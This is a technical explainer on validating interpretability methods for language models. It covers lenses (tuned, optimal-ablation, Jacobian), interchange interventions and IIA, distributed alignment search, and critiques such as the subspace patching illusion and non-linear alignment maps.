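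The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists of changes in token log-probability, after subtracting the average change over all tokens from each list. Tokens to which the network assigns high probability get more weight, so that thousands of unlikely tokens don't dominate the result. The score ignores the overall size of the changes and runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose there are only three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the", with equal weights, and an intervention changes the lens's output by (1, −1, 0). If the network's output changes by (2, −2, 0), the alignment is 1, because both outputs shift from "John" to "Mary". If it changes by (−2, 2, 0), the alignment is −1. If it changes by (−1, −1, 2), the alignment is 0, because the network's output shifts towards "the" without changing the preference between the two names.

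For this part of the test, Belrose and colleagues changed the ten most influential directions together, replacing their amounts in one activation with those from another, randomly chosen text. The new values were therefore at least ones the network produces naturally. In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, as expected, since less computation remains between the activation and the output. It was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, which suggests that training made the lens slightly more faithful as well as more accurate.

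### What a search from the lens can miss

In the invented example, the test happened to find direction C, which the network uses and the lens largely misses. The test won't reliably find every such direction, because it searches for the directions that most affect the lens. If the search stops after the first 50, the rest are untested. The lens depends least on those remaining directions, so they are the most likely to include something it has missed.

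Continuing the search until it has covered every direction doesn't solve the problem. Once it has found all the directions the lens depends on, its choice among the rest has nothing to do with the network. Suppose the network relies on a direction *w* that is spread evenly over 100 of these remaining directions. Erasing any one of them removes only 1% of the variation along *w*. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so each erasure would have about one ten-thousandth of the effect of erasing *w*. All 100 directions would look unimportant, and the results would not show that the network depends on *w*.

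Influence is defined for any function *f* that turns an activation into a prediction, so an experimenter could let *f* be the later layers of the network, search for the directions that most affect their output, and then erase those directions from the lens's input. This would test directly for what the lens leaves out. It would also take much more computation, because every trial would run the rest of the network. Belrose and colleagues already describe the search on the much simpler lens as computationally intensive.

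The lens also misses some things by design, because it reads the activation at a single position while later layers can still retrieve information from other words. If information about "Mary" hasn't yet been copied to the final "to" of an IOI sentence, a lens at that position can only estimate what later layers will retrieve.

### The optimal-ablation lens

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed the Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens, which shows what a network could predict from the activation it already has at the final position, without fetching anything more from earlier words. The lens deletes the attention part of every layer after the one under study by replacing its output at that position with a constant. The constants are trained so that the deletion disturbs the network's predictions as little as possible. The other part of each layer, which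 works on one position at a time, runs as usual.

The OCA lens agreed better with the network than the tuned lens did, despite having far fewer parameters to learn. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers, so an OCA lens learns at most 76,800 parameters, while each tuned lens learns more than 2.5 million. On this model, the OCA lens's prediction loss, measured against the network's own output, fell below 0.01 at around layer 35. The tuned lens's loss didn't get that low even at the last layer.

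Li and Janson then compared the lenses on both of Belrose and colleagues' causal requirements, and the OCA lens did better on both at every layer. They had found the original search for directions computationally demanding and unstable, so they calculated an approximate set from each lens in one step. The main comparison therefore tested each lens on its own directions, so it has the same limitation as any search that starts from the lens. They also tried four other interventions, two of which used random directions drawn to match the natural variation of the activations rather than to suit either lens. The OCA lens did better on these too, which is better evidence that it misses less than the tuned lens, although tests with random directions could still miss something the network represents only weakly.

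The OCA lens is successful, but its output is harder to interpret because it runs the later layers' own calculations. A word in the output may be one that those layers computed from the activation rather than one the activation already contained. The lens is therefore better evidence that the network has all the information it needs by layer 35 than that it has found the answer by then.

### How researchers validate lenses in 2026

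Much of the discussion in 2026 concerns the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each number in a function's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change to an activation would affect the network's final state at the same position and at later ones, and average the results over 1,000 texts. If *J* is the average table, the lens is

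JacobianLens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J h*)),

where softmax turns logits into probabilities and norm is the network's usual rescaling. No part of the method is trained to match the network's predictions. It looks for words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce now or later.

Four tests compared the Jacobian, tuned and logit lenses, mainly in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most used prompts written to require an intermediate idea that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

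| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the intermediate word appear near the top of the lens's output? | The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets of prompts, and the tuned lens did worst overall |
| How far does the network's output move after erasing the lens's direction for that word? | About twice as far for the Jacobian lens as for the others on multi-step questions |
| Does swapping one intermediate word for another change the answer to match? | Substantially more often for the Jacobian lens, in models of three sizes |
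| How well does the lens agree with the network's next-token prediction? | The tuned lens did best; through most of the network the Jacobian lens did worst |

Choosing a lens by agreement would thus have ruled out the one that did best on the other three tests. On a question that the model answers with "red" through the intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens already showed "red" at layer 38. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". In roughly the first third of the network, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant *b*, which is the same for every text, so better agreement at those layers gave almost no information about the particular input.

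These results don't show that the Jacobian lens is the most faithful for every purpose. Gurnee and colleagues built the tests around single-word intermediate ideas, which is what their lens is for, and they counted a word as found if it appeared at any layer. None of the four tests is causal basis alignment. They show that directions for certain known words affect the network, but not that everything driving the lens's output also affects the network.

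Using an average Jacobian has limits too. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse it as a local linear approximation, which is accurate only for small changes, and study the bias that appears when researchers apply it more widely. Averaging can also cancel effects. If a direction makes "Mary" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though the network uses it every time. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens's output is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the lens still works mainly with single tokens.

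Independent tests support the Jacobian lens more strongly as a way of reading activations than as a way of changing them. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied it to the language model Minerva-7B and repeated the whole procedure with the logit lens. The Jacobian lens was much better than the logit lens at reading the late middle layers, but the evidence from interventions came from only 25 prompts, 18 of them with the same type of framing, and the automatic scoring of the interventions was unreliable.

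*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, reports a partial replication in the language model Qwen 3.6 27B. Tests with multilingual prompts and with misspelled words succeeded, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimental errors or because the model was weaker. The reviewer expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

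The replication also included a control that other word-swapping tests of a lens should use. On questions that required two facts, the reviewer swapped the direction for the final answer as well as the direction for the intermediate idea. For example, if a model answers "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" by first computing "France", then swapping "France" in the middle layers should work better than swapping "Paris". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate idea worked better. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked at least as well, and the reviewer suspects this is because the directions for words such as "France" and "Paris" were too similar. If they were, a successful swap of "France" would not be evidence that the model had computed the country first.

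## Swapping internal states: interchange interventions

Replacing "France" with another country inside a network tests one guess about one activation. Interchange interventions can test a whole algorithm by swapping in states that the network computed on a different input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher believes that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the sum at a particular place, and then adds the third. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), records the state at that place and inserts it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the researcher is right, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network doesn't use that place, the output will still be 6. If the place holds all three numbers from the first run, the output will be 15.

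### Causal abstraction

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a change inside the network always has the same effect, once translated into the algorithm's terms, as the matching change in the algorithm. In symbols,

α(*N*ᵢ(*x*)) = *A*_α(*i*)(α(*x*))

for every input *x* and every intervention *i* on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm. *N*ᵢ(*x*) stands for all the values in the network when it processes *x* under that intervention, and *A* for the algorithm. As in Palumbo and colleagues' axioms, α translates from the network's terms into the algorithm's.

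The translation depends on an alignment map. In *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), the map gives each variable of the algorithm its own part of the network's state and a rule for reading the variable's value from that part. The rest of the state corresponds to no variable in the algorithm. Other definitions are stricter or looser, and in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) find no consensus about which definition suits which situation.

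Researchers seldom write out the rules for reading intermediate states, because interchange interventions make them unnecessary. Whatever state the network reaches on (4, 5, 6) counts as "the first sum is 9". *PLOT* (2026) also notes that the researcher specifies where to intervene, not how to convert activations into the algorithm's values. This makes the test much easier to run than Palumbo and colleagues' equivalence tests, but a successful swap doesn't show how to read the sum from the activations.

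Swapping also has the advantage of inserting values that the network really produces, unlike zeros or random noise. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason for using such swaps in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. But Erik points out that later parts of the network may still receive a mixture of two inputs' states that no single input would produce.

### The equality task

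The standard example is a task with four objects, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, that is, if (*a* = *b*) = (*c* = *d*). A test of how a network does this has six steps.

1. Write the algorithm. Here it compares *a* with *b*, compares *c* with *d*, and answers "true" if the two comparisons came out the same.
2. Choose which part of the network's state holds each comparison.
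3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
4. Run the network on the source and record the part that should hold, say, the left comparison. Then run the network on the base with that part replaced by the recorded one.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the two answers match.
6. Repeat with many pairs. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

With base (1, 1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6, 6), the algorithm gives the following values.

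| | Left comparison | Right comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | true | false | false |
| Source | false | true | false |
| Base with the source's left comparison | false | false | true |

The swap should produce "true" even though neither input does so by itself, so the network can't pass by ignoring the swap or by repeating the source's answer. A source of (4, 5, 6, 7) would make a weaker test. The swap should still produce "true", but the source's own answer would also be "true", so a part of the network that held only the final answer would pass.

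For *n* pairs of base *b* and source *s*, the score is

IIA = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*N*(*b*; *Z* ← *Z*(*s*)) = *A*(*b*; *V* ← *V*(*s*))],

where *Z* is the part of the network, *V* is the variable it should hold, the arrow means "replaced by", and 1[…] is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

In a small enough task, a researcher can try every swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use three shapes as the objects, which gives 81 inputs. Swapping one comparison requires a base and a source, which can be chosen in 6,561 ways. Swapping both comparisons at once from separate sources can be done in 531,441 ways.

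Larger tasks require a sample, and IIA then depends on how the researcher draws it. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA only measures the network's ordinary agreement with the algorithm. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore treats IIA as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of swaps. Swaps that each replace about 10% of the variables support a different claim from swaps that replace half of them. The choice of source can even change the task. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the source sentence for indirect object identification (IOI) replaces one name with a random one. This tests whether the network prefers the right name to a random name, not whether it can tell the receiver from the giver.

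### The score for doing nothing

If the researcher picks a part of the network that has no effect on the answer, every swap leaves the base's answer unchanged. This is the right result whenever the base and source have the same left comparison. If each comparison is true half the time, that happens in half of all pairs, so a useless alignment map scores 50%.

Replacing the network's entire state also scores 50%. The network then gives the source input's answer, which is correct whenever the right-hand comparison has the same result for both inputs.

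The floor can be higher than 50%. If the researcher draws the objects at random from ten kinds, each comparison is true 10% of the time. Two inputs then have the same left comparison with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, so doing nothing scores 82%. An IIA of 88% would be impressive with a floor of 50% but not with one of 82%. Researchers who report IIA should therefore include the scores for doing nothing, for replacing everything and for always giving the most common answer.

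Geiger, Lu and colleagues dealt with the problem by looking separately at the swaps where the algorithm predicts a changed answer, which they call impactful. An intervention that never changed the network's answer would score zero on these. But in a task with two possible answers, an intervention that always flipped the answer would score 100%, so the other swaps are needed too.

### Learning the alignment map

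Choosing which part of the network represents each variable is the hardest step. Early studies tested one group of units after another, but a network can spread a variable over many units and use the same units for several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network rotates the pair (*p*, *q*) by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting activations and answers "true" if the sum is above 1.8.

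Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Taking *p* from the source should make both inputs true, so the output should be "true". But replacing the base's first activation with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

If the researcher first undoes the rotation, the two states become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first number gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The algorithm was right, and the first test failed only because *p* wasn't in a single unit.

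Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable, and starts with an arbitrary rotation *R*. For a base state *h*_b and a source state *h*_s, the swap is

*h*_new = *h*_b + *R*⁻¹*PR*(*h*_s − *h*_b),

where *P* keeps the dimensions assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero. In words, DAS rotates both states, copies the chosen dimensions from source to base, and rotates back. The network then finishes its run. If it gives a low probability to the answer that the algorithm predicts, training adjusts *R* to raise that probability. The network's weights never change.

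With DAS, the researcher must still search by hand for the right number of dimensions. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, DAS was the best method for locating an algorithm's variables, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual units. But DAS trains the alignment map to make the swaps succeed, so a high IIA score partly reflects the power of the search, which can raise IIA even in a large untrained network.

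### Results by layer

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on the equality task until the networks made no mistakes, even on objects they hadn't seen in training. They then used DAS to test three algorithms. The first computes both comparisons, the second computes only the left comparison and leaves the rest to the final step, and the third stores only the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end.

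| What the layer should hold | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 88–100% | 51–67% | 49–53% |
| Left comparison | 85–99% | 54–65% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 49–52% | 52–55% | 50–52% |
| Both comparisons, searching groups of units without DAS | 60% | 56% | 52% |

The ranges cover layers of 16 and 32 units and several choices of dimensions. All three algorithms always give the right answer, so prediction agreement could not distinguish them, but IIA could. The first layer holds the comparisons in a form that a swap can change, while IIA for the identity of the first object never rises much above the floor.

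By layer 3 the network has probably combined the two comparisons, and a state that holds only the final answer can't score above 50%, so the scores near 50% there don't count against the algorithm. In the 16-unit layer, IIA was 88% with one dimension for each comparison and reached 100% only with eight for each, which is the whole layer. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train the rotation.

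Geiger, Wu and colleagues then tested whether the part assigned to the left comparison held the comparison itself or just the objects *a* and *b*. They trained a second rotation to find the first object's identity inside that part, and it scored 50–51%. The network had apparently discarded the objects and kept only whether they matched.

The same follow-up gave the opposite result for BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a part of layer 9 that seemed to hold whether one word implies the other, and the full algorithm reached an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation found the words themselves inside that part, with an IIA of 97–98%. BERT had stored the two words side by side, and the swaps worked because they moved both words together and later layers could still work out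 the relation. Even a perfect IIA did not show that BERT had already computed the relation in layer 9, where the algorithm placed it.

### What an average hides

An IIA of 78% might mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and useless for others. In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases. They tested swaps between all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples from a language task, then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap worked in both directions.

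Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general method in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, find an alignment map, and test every pair in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs work in both directions. The formal definition requires all pairs to work, but they lower the threshold because a single failure would break up an otherwise good group. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which guards against groups that exist only by chance in the sample.

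Their simplest case is a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(*p* and *q*) or *r*". DAS found a place that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The method split the inputs into those where "*p* and *q*" is false and those where it is true. In the first group the answer is always the same as *r*, which suggests that the place holds only *r*. The 78% average is evidence for this reading rather than for the place holding the final answer. If *p*, *q* and *r* are each true half the time, a place that held only *r* would score 13/16, or 81%, when tested as the final answer.

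IIA was also high in the second group, but this is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. If "*p* and *q*" is true, the answer is always "true", so a swap that does nothing scores 100%. Each group's IIA should therefore be compared with the score that a swap with no effect would get in that group.

The more realistic cases differ greatly on this point. In one, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to name who filled a particular container. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right statement and then looks up the name there. Li and colleagues patched the whole state at the last word of the question, and the swap worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The algorithm held mainly when the right statement was one of the first three or the last. Selecting new inputs by that rule gave an IIA of 90%,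 and selecting them with a classifier that used the model's internal features raised it to 98%. If the four positions are equally common, making no swap would score only about 25%, so this is good evidence that the algorithm describes what the model does at those positions.

The other case concerned the language spoken in a city. A variant of DAS, used to find a part of Llama-3.1-8B that held the language and nothing else about the city, reached an IIA of only 14.3%. Li and colleagues found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the model's answer unchanged, so a useless alignment map would score about as well. Li and colleagues conclude that the part separates a few large language groups without representing language in general.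 The high scores within the groups don't support even that conclusion, because only swaps between groups can test whether the part separates them.

Both studies also left out inputs that the network gets wrong. This avoids counting the network's errors against the explanation, but the results therefore provide no evidence about how the network makes those errors.

### What a perfect score leaves untested

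IIA tests only the variables that the researcher swaps, and some are much easier to get right than others. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested the IOI algorithm as an explanation of GPT-2 and of two circuits taken from it. Swapping the outputs of the heads that copy the receiver's name gave an IIA of 98.5% to 99.5% for all three. Those outputs feed the final prediction almost directly, so swapping them reveals little about how the network chose the name. Swapping the earlier signal, which steers those heads away from the repeated name, distinguished the good circuit from the weaker one more clearly.

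Swapping one variable at a time can also miss errors. Erik describes a network that runs five copies of the same calculation and outputs the majority result, so changing one copy never changes the output. An explanation that wrongly gives the five copies different jobs can therefore pass every test that swaps one copy, and it fails only when the researcher swaps several at once.

The parts of the network that the alignment map leaves out are harder to test, because the researcher never swaps them directly. Those that don't depend on the swapped state keep their normal values for the base input, and those that come after it change only as a result of the swap. If the omitted parts contain a second way of computing the answer that the network uses only on rare inputs, the explanation can still score 100% in a test on common inputs.

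Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Their method starts with a list of candidate explanations and chooses interventions for which their predictions differ. It stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every permitted intervention. If the true explanation is on the list, those predictions are certain to be right, even for permitted interventions that nobody has tried. For networks that read coloured digits, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. But when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the guarantee could fail without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees. A researcher who has tested an alignment map only with swaps based on the algorithm could also add random ones.

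Like the share of matching top answers, IIA ignores how close the network came to giving a different answer. It doesn't record that the tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*" passed its test with a sum of only 1.88 against a threshold of 1.8. The algorithm doesn't predict probabilities, so a researcher can't compare the network's probabilities with it directly. But they can swap in the left comparison from a source in which it has the same value as in the base. If the algorithm is right, the network's probabilities should then hardly change. Causal scrubbing, a related test, uses only swaps that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

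## When a learned intervention produces the effect it reports

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains its alignment map to make swaps succeed, so it can reach a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) without finding a variable the network uses. The swaps may force the right output through parts of the network that normally play no role in the task. Since 2023, researchers have described several ways this can happen, and they disagree about how much it matters.

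### The subspace patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem in a network with three hidden units. Given a number *x*, the network computes the activations (*x*, 0, *x*). It then sums them with weights 0, 2 and 1, so the output is *x*.

The first unit is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third unit carries *x* to the output.

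Take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, so that the two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source contains 4/√2 more of this direction than the base, so the swap adds

(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

to the base state. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100% even though it doesn't include the only unit that carries the signal. The swap measures the difference between the inputs at the disconnected unit and writes it into the dormant one.

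Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 small as it performed indirect object identification (IOI). Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that shows whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to find the other name. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8, which processes each position separately, lies between these two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues had not found that it contributed much to the task. This MLP computes 3,072 activations and reduces them to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its activation dimensions are disconnected.

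DAS searched for a single direction that would reverse the order signal, first in the MLP's activations and then in the residual stream.

| What the experimenters swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
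| Only the part that three name-copying heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of 100% would leave the network with no preference between the names on average, and a negative figure means its preference for the right name grew. Swapping one direction in the MLP removed nearly half the preference, while swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened it. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both comparisons.

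The test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training ones, so overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain the result. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They saw the same pattern with facts, where a learned direction could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact by changing the weights of layers that didn't seem to store it.

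### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard the MLP result as a failed search because the intervention flipped only 4.2% of answers. Their own DAS studies routinely reach much higher figures, such as an IIA of about 85% for a model solving a simple reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had defended using logit differences because several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. Both points are reasonable. The MLP direction shows how an effect size can mislead, but requiring a high IIA would have ruled it out.

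Wu and colleagues also object to the test that removes the disconnected part. They apply it to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides agree really carries the signal. That unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can. Swapping with the second vector alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the test would reject the right answer.

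That calculation depends on the length of the second part, which is only about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales this part to length 1 and expect this to make the result even worse, but the rescaled swap gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because its connected part points the same way. This network has only one output number, so all connected parts lie along a single line and the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones. The test is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP has up to 768 connected dimensions. The comparison with swapping the whole MLP doesn't depend on splitting the direction.

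The remaining disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues reject it and call these directions discoveries about distributed representations, because activations nearly always vary partly in ways that the next step ignores. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for the toy network. Its three units can be rotated so that the misleading direction takes the place of the third unit, so neither is mathematically more real than the other. In a transformer, however, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. Whether or not the direction is called an illusion, the −8% is evidence against the claim that layer 8's MLP normally carries the order of the names.

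### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS normally uses a rotation as its alignment map. Causal abstraction doesn't require this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when the map can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect alignment then exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

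1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. Two different inputs never lead to the same state in any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer would make the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit and still leave one spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

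The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because each input produces a unique state, the map can recover the input from the state, compute the algorithm's variable and put its value in one unit. The spare unit stores everything else needed later. After a swap, the inverse map computes the algorithm's new answer and converts the units back into a network state that produces that answer. The map therefore performs all of the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer.

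The theorem shows that such a map exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments with a reversible neural network as the map. With rotations, IIA on the equality task was much lower by the third layer, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. The more flexible maps scored close to 100% in all three layers, so the drop is partly due to restricting the map to rotations. With the most complex map, IIA exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights. One algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object, had an IIA near 50% with every map, and further experiments suggested that the map was too small to compute it.

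The results for IOI were more extreme. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models cannot do the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't cover them. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the first step onward.

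With linear maps, by contrast, IIA rose roughly in line with the 410-million-parameter model's own ability and came close to 100% only when training was complete. It still sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so Sutter and colleagues suggest that linear maps may also learn part of the task themselves. They face a dilemma because a flexible map can make the test meaningless, while using a linear one means assuming an answer to the disputed question of how networks store information.

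### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

One response is to keep the linear restriction because it has worked so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols do use non-linear representations, so the restriction can miss real variables.

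It also lets some false explanations through. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add one unit that records whether the subject is male or female and has no connection to anything later in the model. A direction halfway between this unit and the direction that controls the verb will now pass as a variable through which the subject's gender determines the verb's number, as in "the woman next to the counter are", even though no part of the model follows such a rule.

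This resembles the three-unit example, but here the model uses the direction that changes the output all the time, and the swap connects that direction to an unrelated concept. Experiments with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations found such features in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Another response is to test the map on new inputs. A map that has memorised how to treat particular inputs should fail, and on IOI the flexible maps did fail when the training and test sentences had no names in common. This helps guard against the construction in the theorem, which amounts to extreme overfitting. But it can't detect a map that uses the wrong pathway just as reliably on new inputs. The connection between a disconnected and a dormant direction works equally well for every name, and Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction kept its effect on new names and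 templates.

### States that the network never produces

As Erik pointed out, a swap can create a mixture of two states that no single input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose all the natural states for one answer lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. They prove that some swaps will produce states outside the region of natural states unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the numbers being swapped. They also tested three common methods, including Boundless DAS, and in each case the altered states differed more from natural states than natural states did from each other.

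Divergence can be harmless. If the next calculation does not depend on a direction, an unusual value along that direction has no effect on the result. If later layers use only the sign of a number, replacing 5 with 2 may create a combination that never occurs naturally without affecting the output. Whether a divergence is acceptable depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out in a layer's output does not affect a claim about that output, but it may still alter individual units inside the layer and so undermine a claim about them.

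The harmful kind activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, one that is inactive for natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. In their example, a layer passes four numbers to three units, and each unit outputs zero if its total is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: *h*₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄

The network answers A if the sum of the three outputs is above zero, and B otherwise. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The A states activate unit 1 or unit 2, and no natural state activates unit 3.

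An experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 stay at zero, unit 3 outputs 0.5, and the network answers A. The intervention works, but only through unit 3, which never contributes to a natural A.

The same change can have a second effect that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which becomes more likely as another number in the context rises. After the intervention, the network switches to C once that number passes 0.75, whereas with natural states it would have to pass 1.25. An experimenter who tested only low values of that number would see the switch from B to A but miss the lower threshold for C.

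Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss to reduce divergence. It pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the variable values the swap is meant to produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In artificial tasks, maps trained with the term also transferred better to new classes. But a hidden pathway may still be active when swapped states are closer to natural ones, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for deciding which divergences are harmful. They recommend reporting any divergence that affects later layers and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

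### How a part can have more effect than the whole

Suppose a swap raises two numbers inside a network by 1 each, and the output is 3 times the first number minus 2 times the second. Swapping only the first number raises the output by 3, swapping only the second lowers it by 2, and swapping both raises it by 1. On these inputs the two numbers always change together, so the network itself only ever raises the output by 1, a third of the effect of swapping the first number alone.

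Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of a state's parts add up to the effect of the whole when the parts are at right angles and the change is small enough for the rest of the network to respond almost linearly. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the output in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose using whole-state patching, which swaps the entire state at a chosen place, as the reference for any learned swap. Whole-state patching involves no training, so the network itself produces its effect.

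The main example is the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B judging a film review that includes the words "sweet" and "cherished". The model calculates its output from its last state alone, so patching that entire state changes the answer exactly as much as switching to the other review. On a scale where that effect is 1, patching only the direction that DAS found in this state has an effect of 2.98, so the rest of the state must contribute about −2.

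Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether the excess arises because the remainder holds some other feature that interferes with the one under study, which DAS would be right to leave out. They used sentences with singular and plural subjects. In an existing set, the noun changed along with the number, for example from "senators" to "minister". When they changed only the number, the excess was about as large as before.

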